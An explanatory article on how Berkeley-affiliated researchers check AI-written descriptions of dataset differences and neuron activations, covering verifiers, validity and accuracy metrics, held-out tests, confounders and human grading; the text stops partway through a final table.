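# Validating AI-written descriptions of datasets and neurons in UC Berkeley research

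## What these systems produce and what "correct" means

An automatic description system uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to describe patterns in data. Given two large collections of text, it writes a short phrase that is true more often of texts in one collection than in the other. Given a neuron, a small unit inside a neural network, it writes a phrase for the kind of text that makes the neuron's output large. Without such a system, a person would have to read thousands of samples. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and close collaborators have built several of these systems since 2022. A phrase can read well and still be false, so the researchers have also had to devise tests, which do not all measure the same thing.

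### Airline reviews and a neuron

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared customers' concerns in reviews of Air Canada and its low-cost subsidiary, Air Canada Rouge. Their system, D5, reported that the Rouge reviews more often fit the description "mentions lack of legroom", a finding an airline manager could act on if it is true.

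The neuron example comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. As the model processes a text, it computes a number, called an activation, for each neuron at every token (a word or a piece of a word). In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to describe all 458,752 neurons of this type in the model. For one of them, the excerpts with the highest activations included a shareholder notice in capital letters, a software bug report, a sentence in Russian and an Italian sentence about black holes. One candidate description, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", sounds reasonable but was almost useless for predicting the neuron's activations. The best candidate was a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The notice contains "ABLE", the bug report "NOTABUG" and the Italian sentence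 "stabilito".

### Proposing, then checking

Both systems work in two stages. A proposer reads a few samples and writes candidate descriptions. A verifier then checks each candidate against many more samples, and the system ranks or discards candidates based on the results.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) adopted this split in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* because their proposer, GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once. They showed it five texts from each distribution, repeated this with different texts until they had 60 candidate descriptions, and had a question-answering model test each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts. The system then output the five best descriptions.

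The descriptions also need checking because the proposer often saw extreme examples. For two thirds of the prompts, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart and gave the proposer only the texts the classifier sorted most confidently. This makes a difference easier to spot, but a phrase that fits ten extreme examples may fit few ordinary ones.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the design to images with a system called VisDiff. Its proposer works from 20 images from each set, and its verifier, which they call a ranker, scores each candidate description on all the images. The design is still in use, although GPT-3 is long obsolete. *RadDiff* (2026) applies it to radiology images, again with 20 from each set, on the grounds that no model can reliably reason over thousands of images at once.

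For a neuron, the two collections are the texts that activate it strongly and all other texts. Zhong and colleagues framed the problem this way in 2022. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for every neuron in GPT-2, an older model. Choi and colleagues built on that work. Their proposer reads 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the highest activations, and they test whether another model can use the description to predict activations on excerpts outside that set.

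Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, wanted descriptions of what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines attract clicks. They changed the order of work so that most of the search happens on numbers, before any description exists. First they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each text's numerical representation as a few active units out of many. Next they pick the units that best predict the outcome. A language model, the proposer, then describes those units in words. It reads ten texts with high activation and ten with low activation, and a verifier scores the candidate descriptions on 200 more.

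Only some of this work was done entirely at Berkeley. Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the 2022 paper, were all in Berkeley's computer science division, and the D5 authors were all at Berkeley too. VisDiff was a joint project with Stanford. Rajiv Movva and Emma Pierson are at Berkeley, and their three co-authors are at Cornell and Cornell Tech. Choi and colleagues published through Transluce, a separate non-profit according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Their link to Berkeley is their co-author Steinhardt, who is an assistant professor there and Transluce's co-founder and chief executive, according to MATS's profile page *Jacob Steinhardt*.

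### A description is a yes-or-no statement

To check a description on many samples, the verifier needs a statement that is true or false of each individual sample. Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this a predicate. In their example, the predicate "mentions about family" is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school".

Language models do not reliably write in this form. When asked how two collections differ, GPT-3 would produce descriptions of one such as "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms". Nobody can check a comparison like this against a single text, so the D5 system rewrites it as "includes slang or colloquial terms".

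Some cases are harder to repair. When the system compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, this can only be true of the American Airlines reviews, so it would show a difference even if Delta's staff were just as rude. The description should have left out the airline's name.

Even a well-formed predicate can be vague. For example, "I woke up this morning" mentions only one person, the speaker, so it is unclear whether it satisfies "mentions people". A verifier has to decide whether it does, and the measured difference depends on that decision.

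### Measuring the difference

The 2022 paper used a looser definition, in which a description compares two texts. Write h(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider text x₁ to fit the description better than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. Under this definition "is longer in sentence length" makes perfect sense. The researchers then defined classification accuracy:

CA(h) = the average of h(x₁, x₀), with x₁ drawn at random from one collection and x₀ from the other.

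A description's score is the probability that a random text from the first collection fits it better than a random text from the second. A perfect description scores 1, and one unrelated to the difference between the collections scores about 0.5, which is chance level.

For D5, Zhong and colleagues moved to predicates on single texts and to a measure they call validity. Let T(h, x), between 0 and 1, be how certain people are that description h is true of text x. In practice they asked three crowd workers, scored the answers from 0 for "Certainly No" to 1 for "Certainly Yes", and took the average. Then:

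V(h) = the mean of T(h, x) over corpus A − the mean of T(h, x) over corpus B.

If the raters are always certain, V is the difference between two percentages. A description that is true of 46% of the texts in A and 30% of those in B has V = 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16. Zhong and colleagues estimated the same value for "mentions lack of legroom", with the Rouge reviews as corpus A. But V would also be 0.16 if the percentages were 16% and 0%, or 96% and 80%. V alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the difference would matter to an airline.

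For a strict yes-or-no property, classification accuracy equals ½ + V/2 if a pair counts as one half when the description fits both texts or neither. A V of 0.16 and an accuracy of 0.58 therefore describe the same modest difference. The conversion is useful for comparing papers, though it is no longer exact when raters give answers like "Likely Yes".

People can rate only a sample of the texts, so an estimated V may be partly luck. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. For the legroom description it was 0.00115, or roughly 1 in 870. The p-value also depends on how many texts people rated and how much the ratings vary, so a small p-value does not imply a large difference. In a comparison of happy moments described by women and by men, "mentions children or family" had half the V of the legroom description (0.08),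 yet its p-value was more than a hundred times smaller.

### Four meanings of "correct"

Calling a description "correct" can mean that it is true of the data, matches a reference description, predicts a neuron's activity, or names a cause. A description can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

V and classification accuracy measure whether a description holds more often on one side. Usually many descriptions do, so a true description may not be the one a user most needs. In one VisDiff comparison of two sets of dining-table photographs, "birthday party" was a valid difference, but "people posing for a picture" separated the sets better.

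A description can also be judged by whether it matches a reference, which requires someone to know the answer beforehand. Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore generated the texts themselves. In a typical problem, corpus A is entirely in English and corpus B entirely in French, while between 60% and 100% of corpus A is about sports and the same share of corpus B is about art. The stated goal is to find differences in topic, so the reference is "is sports-related". The answer "is in English" is true of every text in A and none in B, so its V is 1, but it gets no credit because it doesn't match the reference.

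References written by people can also be wrong. Researchers had long used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The 2022 system described the two classes as "is a quote from a film review" and "is a plot summary of a film". Zhong, Snell and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the sentences came from exactly those two sources. Grading the system against the accepted labels of "subjective" and "objective" would have lowered its score for giving the better description.

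The English and French example also raises the issue of relevance, which Zhong and colleagues (2023) treat as a separate requirement from validity. Suppose a user compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style. "Achieves higher scores" has a very high V by definition but doesn't help that user. The researchers therefore rate each description 2, 1 or 0 for relevance to the user's goal. Here, "write in first person" gets a 2, "use the word 'I'" gets a 1 because it hints at style, and "argue for abortion" gets a 0, even if it is true. Unlike V, which is meant to be objective, these ratings are subjective because they depend on what the user wanted.

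Researchers usually test a neuron's description by checking how well it predicts the neuron's activations. Choi and colleagues have a model read the description and predict the activation at each token. They then compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

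Precision and recall are simpler measures if the only question is whether the neuron fires at all. Movva and colleagues define precision as how often the neuron fires when the described concept is present, and recall as how often the concept is present when the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 texts, and the broad description "technical terms" is true of 400 texts, including 90 of those 100. Recall is 90%, but precision is only 22.5% (90 out of 400). Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. In this example, it is 0.36.

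Movva and colleagues also proved a result that connects the description of a neuron to claims about the data. Take an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the difference in its average between texts where a neuron fires and texts where it does not the neuron's separation. Define the separation of a description in the same way, by whether the concept is present. The two separations can differ by at most

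The formula divides (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) by either the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the neuron does not fire, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the neuron's separation is 0.30, precision and recall are both 90%, and the neuron and the concept each appear in 5% of texts. The limit is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, so the description's separation must be at least 0.195. With the 22.5% precision of "technical terms", the limit exceeds 0.77, which is too large to guarantee any separation. A loose description of a highly predictive neuron may therefore not be predictive itself.

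None of these measures establishes a cause. Women's accounts of happy moments mention family more often than men's, but Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out that women may mention people of every kind more often, in which case family has no special role. To try to rule out such alternatives, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method of Movva and colleagues to account for other variables the researcher names when choosing units. This helps only with alternatives that researchers have thought of and measured.

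Randomized data help too, but only partly. Movva and colleagues studied headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown each visitor one of two headlines for the same article, so a real difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But two headlines differ in many ways at once, and a feature such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" might only accompany the wording that caused the difference.

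A description may perfectly predict when a neuron fires without showing whether the firing affects the model's output. To test for a causal effect, a researcher has to alter the activation artificially and see whether the output changes as the description implies. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count such interventions among the most rigorous tests available and found that most automated measures were still correlational.

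## Testing a description on data the system has not seen

A proposer that reads only five texts from each collection can easily describe a difference that arose by chance. If 30% of the texts in both collections mention food, there is about a 3% chance that at least three of the five texts from the first collection mention it and none of the five from the second do. Texts have hundreds of properties, so most prompts will contain a few accidental differences like this, and the proposer cannot distinguish them from real ones. Researchers can address this by testing each description on other texts. The strength of that evidence depends on where those texts come from and whether the researchers have already used them to choose the description.

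### How three systems score their candidates

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues built 30 prompts, each with a different set of texts, and took two completions from each to get their 60 candidates. Their verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. They showed it one text from each collection and asked, for example, "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Then they swapped the two texts and asked again. Write q(x₁, x₀) = 1 if the model answers yes when x₁ is sentence A, and 0 if it answers no. The score for one pair is:

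½ × (q(x₁, x₀) − q(x₀, x₁) + 1)

A pair scores 1 if the verifier says yes only in the first order, and 0 if it says yes only in the swapped order. If it gives the same answer both times, the pair scores ½, so a verifier that always says yes gives every description a chance-level score. The average over 400 random pairs estimates classification accuracy, with a standard error of at most 0.025. The system outputs the five candidates with the highest averages. There is no minimum score, so it would output five descriptions even for two identical collections.

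For D5, in 2023, Zhong and colleagues first split each corpus in half. The system could use only the "exploration" half, and they reserved the "validation" half for people evaluating the results. The verifier was Flan-T5, a language model that they trained further on crowd workers' ratings of 3,138 pairs of a description and a text. They grouped those ratings by problem, so that the verifier for any given problem had never trained on ratings from it. If T′(h, x) is this verifier's judgement of whether description h is true of text x, then:

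V′(h) is the mean of T′(h, x) over the exploration half of corpus A minus the mean of T′(h, x) over the exploration half of corpus B.

This is the formula for V, except that a model replaces the human raters and the exploration half replaces the validation half. A t-test on the verifier's judgements then gives a p-value, p′. D5 drops every candidate with p′ above 0.001, so unlike the 2022 system, it can return nothing.

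Instead of a verifier that answers questions, Dunlap and colleagues used CLIP in VisDiff. CLIP is a model that turns images and phrases into comparable vectors. For each image, VisDiff computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the description's, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. It then ranks descriptions by AUROC, the probability that a random image from the first set has a higher similarity than a random image from the second. This is classification accuracy again, but with CLIP's similarity determining which image fits the description better. VisDiff also runs a t-test on the similarities and drops descriptions with p-values above 0.05, a threshold fifty times looser than D5's.

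### Which checks used reserved data

All three verifiers processed far more data than a single prompt could hold, but none used data the researchers had set aside for a final test.

| Check | Data | Rule for passing | Reserved in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 system, UnifiedQA | 400 random pairs from the two collections | Among the top five | No |
| D5, Flan-T5 | Exploration half | p′ of 0.001 or less | No |
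| D5, crowd workers | Fewer than 200 texts from the validation half | p below 0.07, after allowing for multiple tests | Yes |
| VisDiff, CLIP | All images in both sets | p below 0.05, then ranked by AUROC | No |

A larger sample rules out most coincidences in the prompt, since a phrase that fits five texts by luck will usually fail on hundreds of others. But choosing the highest scorer on that sample also favors candidates that got lucky on it. If 60 worthless candidates each had a true accuracy of 0.5 and their errors were independent, the best would be expected to score about 0.56 on 400 pairs, but only about 0.5 on 400 new ones. Researchers therefore need texts that played no part in the selection to get an unbiased score for the winning description, and D5's validation half provides them.

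Human ratings are expensive, so Zhong and colleagues ran that final test on only 21 of the 3,296 descriptions D5 produced, at a cost of about $1,500. Thirteen passed. That pass rate is a poor guide to the other 3,275, because the researchers picked the 21 by hand, looking for descriptions that were relevant, easy for crowd workers to judge and likely to reach a small p-value on a small sample. The eight that failed may still be true, since a test on fewer than 200 texts can miss a small difference.

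With small image sets, the "larger sample" may not be much larger. VisDiff's proposer runs three times, each on 20 random images per set. Most sets in its benchmark contain 100 images, so on average the proposer has already seen about 49 of the 100 that the verifier scores.

Later systems have kept the same basic check. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a toolkit for analysing text data in which a language model marks whether each document in the two datasets has the property. A difference of more than one percentage point between the datasets counts as valid. This is V′ with a minimum difference instead of a significance test. The rule is lenient for small datasets. If 10% of documents in both sources have the property, and each dataset is a random sample of 1,000 documents from its source, a gap of more than one point in the predicted direction will appear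 by chance more than one time in five.

### Checks that do not depend on the verifier

Testing on held-out data cannot reveal a mistake that the verifier makes on every sample. To detect such a mistake, researchers need to measure the property another way, as they did in several cases.

The 2022 system compared spam with ordinary text messages and reported that the spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". Zhong and colleagues found that their verifier detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule would. They trained a separate classifier on the dataset, and it reached 99% accuracy on messages of the same kind. They then gave it ten of their own research messages that contained URLs, and it labelled all ten as spam. When they removed the URLs, it labelled none as spam.

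Each message was otherwise unchanged, so the URL must have caused the change of label. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows how a classifier trained on the data behaves, and only indirectly that URLs are more common in the spam. Counting URLs in both classes would have tested the description directly. Ten messages is also a small sample. If URLs determined the label for only 74% of such messages, a result of ten out of ten would still occur about one time in twenty.

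Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to find out where ResNet, a family of image classifiers, goes wrong. They compared images that two ResNet models both misclassified with images they classified correctly, and one of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". To check it without CLIP, they ran an object detector to find images containing people. They kept only object classes with roughly equal numbers of images with and without people, so that a difference could not arise merely because people appear more often in the harder classes. Accuracy was lower when people were present:

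| Model | Images with people | Images without people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 |
| Ensemble | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 |

The gaps for ResNet-50 and the ensemble are a little smaller than the "3-4%" that Dunlap and colleagues give in their text, but all three gaps are in the same direction. The detector tested for a broader property than the one described, since a person can appear in a photograph without interacting with anything. Something other than the people may also be confusing the models, since photographs with people in them may be more cluttered or show the labelled object at a smaller size.

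The most complete of these follow-ups changed both the data and the measuring instrument. Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written prompts. They gave both versions the same prompts, so differences in the images could not come from differences in the prompts. VisDiff proposed its descriptions from images made with one collection of prompts, PartiPrompts, and the researchers tested them on images made with another, DiffusionDB.

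The scores barely changed between the two collections. "Vibrant colors", which was more true of version 2, had an AUROC of 0.72 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second. "Artworks placed on stands or in frames" went from 0.64 to 0.66. If VisDiff had only picked up quirks of the first collection, these scores should have fallen towards 0.5.

Those scores still came from CLIP, so the researchers also measured the images directly. Average colour saturation was 112.61 for version 2 and 110.45 for version 1 on PartiPrompts, and 97.96 and 93.49 on DiffusionDB. Both differences are in the direction described, but they are only about 2% and 5%, and saturation is only part of what makes colours look vibrant. To check for frames, the researchers searched the DiffusionDB images for long, straight white lines and found them in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's.

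A direct check of image metadata supported part of one VisDiff finding and cast doubt on the rest. VisDiff compared ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it. Its top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues suspected that the newer photographs came from a later period. According to the metadata, people had uploaded 72% of them between 2012 and 2013 and the rest between 2013 and 2014, while all the ImageNet images dated from 2010 or earlier. But those uploads were to Flickr, a different photo-sharing site, so the description probably captures a style of photograph rather than its source. Testing more images from the same two datasets would not have revealed this, because CLIP would have kept giving Instagram-like photographs high scores.

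### A real difference with the wrong explanation

If a description passes on held-out data and the verifier has interpreted it correctly, the difference it describes is very probably real. The description may still suggest a false explanation for that difference.

D5's finding that women's happy moments mention children or family more often than men's is one of the 13 that passed with human raters on the validation half. The whole difference could arise because women mention people of every kind more often. In an invented example, 60% of women's moments and 40% of men's mention another person, and 40% of those moments mention family in both groups. Family then appears in 24% of women's moments and 16% of men's. The difference, V, is 0.08, the value the researchers estimated, even though women who write about people are no more likely than men who do to write about family.

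In that case V would be about 0.08 in any random half of the data. Splitting a corpus tests whether a pattern extends to more texts from the same source, but a pattern explained by another variable, a confounder, extends to them too. To test for a confounder, someone has to think of it and then hold that variable constant, here by looking only at moments that mention another person. Zhong and colleagues suggest that language models could propose such controls.

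They also point out that human raters can create a false difference. If raters unconsciously associate women's activities with family, they may mark more of the women's texts as mentioning family. Testing the description on new texts would not remove this bias.

### Differences that reverse within subgroups

Sometimes the pooled result points in the opposite direction from the result in a subgroup. For example, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, ran the method of Movva and colleagues on a dataset of US Congress speeches from 2005 to 2007. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the features that best predicted a Republican speaker (p < 0.001). This phrase is a procedural request that comes mainly from whichever party holds the majority, and 95% of the speeches in the dataset come from sessions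 with a Republican majority.

Sengupta and colleagues report that the phrase lost its predictive power once they controlled for the session, and that the association reversed when they looked only at sessions with a Democratic majority. This case supports their criticism of earlier methods for relying on predictions for held-out examples. A random held-out sample of these speeches would also be about 95% from Republican-majority sessions, so the phrase would pass a test on that sample.

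In a made-up example, majority-party speakers use the phrase in 10% of their speeches and minority-party speakers in 4%, and each party gives half the speeches in every session. Across the whole dataset, Republicans use it in 9.7% of speeches and Democrats in 4.3%, so V is 0.054. Within Republican-majority sessions V is 0.06, and within Democratic-majority sessions it is −0.06. The description is true of the dataset as a whole, but using it to identify Republicans in a Democratic-majority session would give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

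*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, by Xu, Liu and Ai of the University of Maryland, applies this kind of control during the search. The system looks for differences that hold within groups defined by a covariate, which is another recorded variable such as a speech's session or topic.

Xu, Liu and Ai offer two ways to do this. One subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcome, leaving only differences within groups, and gives rare groups extra weight so that large ones do not dominate the result. This method assumes that a difference runs in the same direction in every group. It would fail in the invented Congress example, where the adjusted gap would still be 5.4 points in the Republicans' favour without the extra weight, and the two groups would cancel to zero with it. The other method adds the product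 of each feature and the covariate as a new variable, so that a feature can have a different effect in each group. It can detect a reversal, but it multiplies the number of variables, and its estimates become unstable when a group is small.

Tests on summaries of congressional bills, where the researchers knew the right answers, showed this trade-off. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well each recovered description matched the intended one on held-out texts. In one test, the distinguishing topics swapped between the two corpora in 2011. The method that allows separate effects scored 0.58, and the original method without covariates scored 0.36. Subtracting averages did not significantly help. In another test, the topics of interest were rare in one corpus, but the direction of the difference was constant. At the most extreme imbalance, subtracting averages and reweighting scored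 0.53, the original method scored 0.23, and allowing separate effects scored 0.21. A researcher therefore has to judge beforehand whether a reversal is plausible.

The evidence from real data is more limited. The researchers ran the reweighted method on the same congressional speeches and on transcripts of mathematics lessons, and two experts for each dataset rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Descriptions found only by the reweighted method averaged 3.10 and those found only by the original averaged 2.50, but there were just five of each. For Congress, the covariate was whether a speech discussed policy or procedure, not which party held the majority, and procedural language remained prominent in both methods' output.

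The choice of covariate is therefore a substantive decision. Xu, Liu and Ai acknowledge that their methods cannot determine which covariate to use or establish that a description is causal.

### Changing the text or the design

With random assignment, researchers don't need to list every confounder. Sengupta and colleagues used it with a large consumer brand to test one of their system's hypotheses, that more visitors would complete a sign-up form if it was horizontally centred and had a soft shadow. They sent half the web traffic to the existing design and half to the new one. The new design brought in 15,100 sign-ups, 344% more than the 3,400 from the old one.

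Visitors were shown one of the designs at random, so the new design almost certainly caused the increase. It is less clear whether the centring, the shadow or both were responsible, because the new design included both changes and was compared only with the existing page. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed to test versions with one change each.

Removing politeness from a speech also changes its other qualities, whereas a URL can be deleted from a message without affecting the rest. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They take a feature that correlates with a label, such as how civil a comment at a city council meeting is, and artificially strengthen it inside a language model as it writes. This produces versions of a text with more or less of the feature, which researchers could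 then show to randomly chosen readers.

The new versions usually differ in other ways as well, so simply comparing readers' responses would give a biased estimate of the feature's effect. Feldman and colleagues address this by taking a numerical representation of the whole text, removing whatever the feature itself predicts, and controlling for the rest. Controlling for the full representation would make the effect impossible to estimate, because the representation also contains the feature, and holding it fixed leaves no comparable texts that differ in that feature. In simulations with a known average effect, their method had substantially less bias and overall error than controlling for the full representation. The texts in those simulations came from language models, but the responses came from formulas, so how well the method works with human readers is untested.

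## Comparing descriptions with human judgement

Researchers have asked people, the intended readers of these descriptions, to judge them in several ways. People have marked whether a description fits each individual text, graded whole descriptions against ones that other people wrote, and written their own descriptions to compare with the system's. These methods don't measure whether a true description is useful, so researchers have also asked people about usefulness.

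### Labelling individual texts

Validity and classification accuracy are both averages of human labels. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues settled each comparison of two texts by a majority vote of crowd workers. For D5 they offered workers six answers about each text. Five make up the scale from "Certainly No" to "Certainly Yes", with "Neutral" worth 0.5. The sixth, "Confusing/Cannot be decided", counts as two scores of 0.5, so it pulls the average towards 0.5 more than "Neutral" does. If two workers answer "Certainly Yes" and the third chooses "Confusing/Cannot be decided", the text scores 0.75, compared with 0.83 if the third answers "Neutral".

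Zhong and colleagues also tried to keep raters from making the common error of accepting a description because something related to it is true. Their instructions include an airline review that praises the staff and calls the flight enjoyable. The right answer for "mentions that the breakfast is good" is "Certainly No", because the review doesn't mention breakfast. Workers had to pass an eight-question test with at most one mistake before taking part.

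Labelling this carefully is expensive. The 21 D5 findings the researchers sent to crowd workers cost about $71 each, and at that rate labelling all 3,296 findings would have cost about $235,000. The actual cost would probably have been higher, because the researchers had picked findings they expected to confirm with few labels.

### Grading against a human-written description

Grading a whole description takes one judgement instead of hundreds, but it requires a reference description. Zhong and colleagues used 54 existing classification tasks, each sorting texts into two classes. The classes include topics, opinions (such as being against feminism) and properties like bad grammar. Each task came with an average of 2.2 human-written descriptions of one class.

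The researchers compared five versions of their 2022 system. Each version produced five descriptions per task, or 1,350 in total. The authors graded all of them by hand, without knowing which version had written which:

- A: mostly the same meaning as a reference, as with "is related to sports" and "is about sports".
- B: close but different, as with "is about sports team" and "is about sports".
- C: a different meaning that tends to occur with the reference, as with needing shelter and an earthquake.
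- D: unrelated.

A version's result on a task was the best grade among its five descriptions.

| Version | A | B | C | D | Share with A or B | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Curie, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% | 0.899 |
| Untuned Curie, verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% | 0.907 |
| Tuned Curie, verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% | 0.927 |
| Tuned Davinci, verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% | 0.930 |
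| Fixed list, verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% | 0.916 |

Curie is a smaller version of GPT-3 and Davinci a larger one. The researchers tuned both on 302 descriptions, each paired with texts that fitted it and texts that did not. To check whether tuning had merely taught the model to repeat its training examples, they also tested a "fixed list" version that had to choose from those 302 descriptions. It gave a close match on 10 tasks, compared with 33 for tuned Curie, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than repetition.

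The verifier raised untuned Curie's share of close matches from 7% to 31%. The researchers did not systematically test the tuned models without the verifier, so its effect on them is less clear. They did notice that tuned proposers still sometimes wrote unrelated descriptions or described one particular text at length, and that the verifier helped remove these.

The 76% depends on giving the system five attempts. With only the verifier's top-ranked description counted, tuned Davinci has a close match on 32 of the 54 tasks (59%). That description has the same meaning as a reference on only 13 tasks, one fewer than for tuned Curie. Including the second-ranked description doubles Davinci's count to 26. The verifier was therefore good at ranking a suitable description near the top but often put a less exact one above it, so it is better to read all five than to rely on the first.

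Blind grading stops graders from favouring one version over another, but it protects less against scores that are too high overall. The authors knew that every description came from some version of their own system, and a generous grader would raise all the scores together. Some grades look generous, such as the B for "is about learning something new" when the reference was "contains a definition". If only A grades counted, the best version would score 57% instead of 76%.

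### A similarity score that barely moved

The researchers first tried to avoid hand grading by using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities. For each task, they compared all five descriptions with every reference and kept the highest score.

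BERTScore ranked the four main versions in the same order as the human graders, but its values hardly differed. From the worst version to the best, the share of close matches rose from 7% to 76%, while BERTScore rose only from 0.899 to 0.930. A system that wrote unrelated descriptions on 44 of 54 tasks still scored about 0.9. One likely reason is that all the descriptions are short English phrases with similar grammar, and BERTScore gives such phrases high scores even when their subjects differ.

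BERTScore also reversed one comparison, ranking the fixed list above untuned Curie with the verifier even though human graders found fewer close matches in the fixed list's output (10 against 17). The fixed list produced more descriptions that were merely related to the reference, which may have raised its score. BERTScore was also a poor guide on individual tasks. Tuned Davinci scored more than 0.005 higher than tuned Curie on 46% of tasks and more than 0.005 lower on 31%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the measure was too hard to interpret and relied on their own grades.

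### When the reference is wrong

Hand grading can also mark down an accurate description when the reference is inaccurate. The reference for the SUBJ dataset labels its two groups of sentences "subjective" and "objective". The system described them as film reviews and plot summaries, and the graders gave each description a D because neither resembled the reference. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and confirmed that the system's descriptions were the accurate ones.

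The best version received a D on only six of the 54 tasks, two of which were the SUBJ tasks. Counting those two as correct would raise its score from 76% to 80%. The error also affected other research. Several groups had used SUBJ to measure whether language models can recognise subjectivity with few or no examples, but a model could do well on it by recognising film reviews.

Zhong and Klein wrote one of those earlier papers with two other colleagues, and the 54 tasks and their reference descriptions came from it. The people grading the system therefore included two who had helped to assemble the reference descriptions, and they had not noticed the mistake until the system gave a different answer. A low grade against a human reference can mean that either the description or the reference is wrong, and finding out which requires checking the data.

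A description can also be useful even when it differs from a correct reference. In MNLI, a widely used dataset, the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. The researchers gave their system only the second sentences, and it described the contradictions as "contains a negative statement". That is not what contradiction means, so the description would score lower when compared with the official label. But other researchers had already shown in 2018 that contradictions in MNLI contain words like "not" and "never" unusually often, and that some models exploit this without considering the first sentence.

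### Competing with a person

A contest between a person and the system avoids this problem, because neither description has to count as the right answer in advance. Zhong and colleagues ran one using clusters of similar sentences. They had a program sort 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia articles into 64 clusters, then chose ten clusters at random. For each one, an author of the paper read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then read the system's five best descriptions and picked a favourite. Crowd workers labelled pairs of sentences for both descriptions, which gave each description a classification accuracy.

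The system averaged 0.80 and the author 0.77, so the system's description correctly matched the sentence from the cluster in about three more pairs per hundred. The scores suggest that the two were close, but with only ten clusters, the gap is weak evidence that the system was better.

The rules also favoured the system. It had five attempts to the author's one, and a person chose among them, so the 0.80 partly reflects that person's choice. A fairer contest would have used the system's first choice, or let the author write five descriptions and had someone else pick. The author also saw only 20 sentences, while the verifier checked each candidate on 400 pairs, but this is harder to object to because the system is meant to spare people the reading. The contest's main strength is that crowd workers decided the scores, not the author who took part. Researchers have held similar contests for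 descriptions of neurons, scoring each side by how well its descriptions predict the neuron's activity.

### Rating relevance

D5 users state a goal, whereas cluster descriptions aren't written for a particular user. Zhong and colleagues tested whether telling the proposer the goal led to more relevant descriptions. They chose 100 problems with different goals. For each problem, they sampled two candidate descriptions from a proposer that was given the goal and two from one that wasn't, for a total of 400. Three authors rated each candidate 2, 1 or 0 for relevance, without knowing which proposer had written it.

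| Candidates | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Rated 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the goal | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1.68 |
| Without the goal | 52% | 16% | 32% | 1.20 |

These ratings are opinions, so it matters how far the three authors agreed. Simple percentage agreement can mislead here. If two people each give a 2 to most descriptions, they will often agree even when they choose at random. Kappa corrects for this:

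κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average over pairs of authors was 0.56, which the researchers call moderate. Over all 400 candidates, about 65.5% of the ratings were 2, 12.5% were 1 and 22% were 0. Two people who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree 49% of the time. A kappa of 0.56 therefore means that pairs agreed on roughly 78% of the candidates on average, assuming the ordinary form of kappa, which treats every disagreement as equally serious.

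The authors disagreed about roughly one candidate in five. This makes judgements about the relevance of a particular description less reliable, but it matters much less for the comparison between proposers, because each author's ratings, taken alone, favoured the candidates written with the goal (p < 10⁻⁷ for all three).

To find out whether the result depended on the authors, the researchers repeated the ratings with crowd workers and three language models:

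| Evaluator | Average with goal | Average without | Gap | Rank correlation with the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.48 | – |
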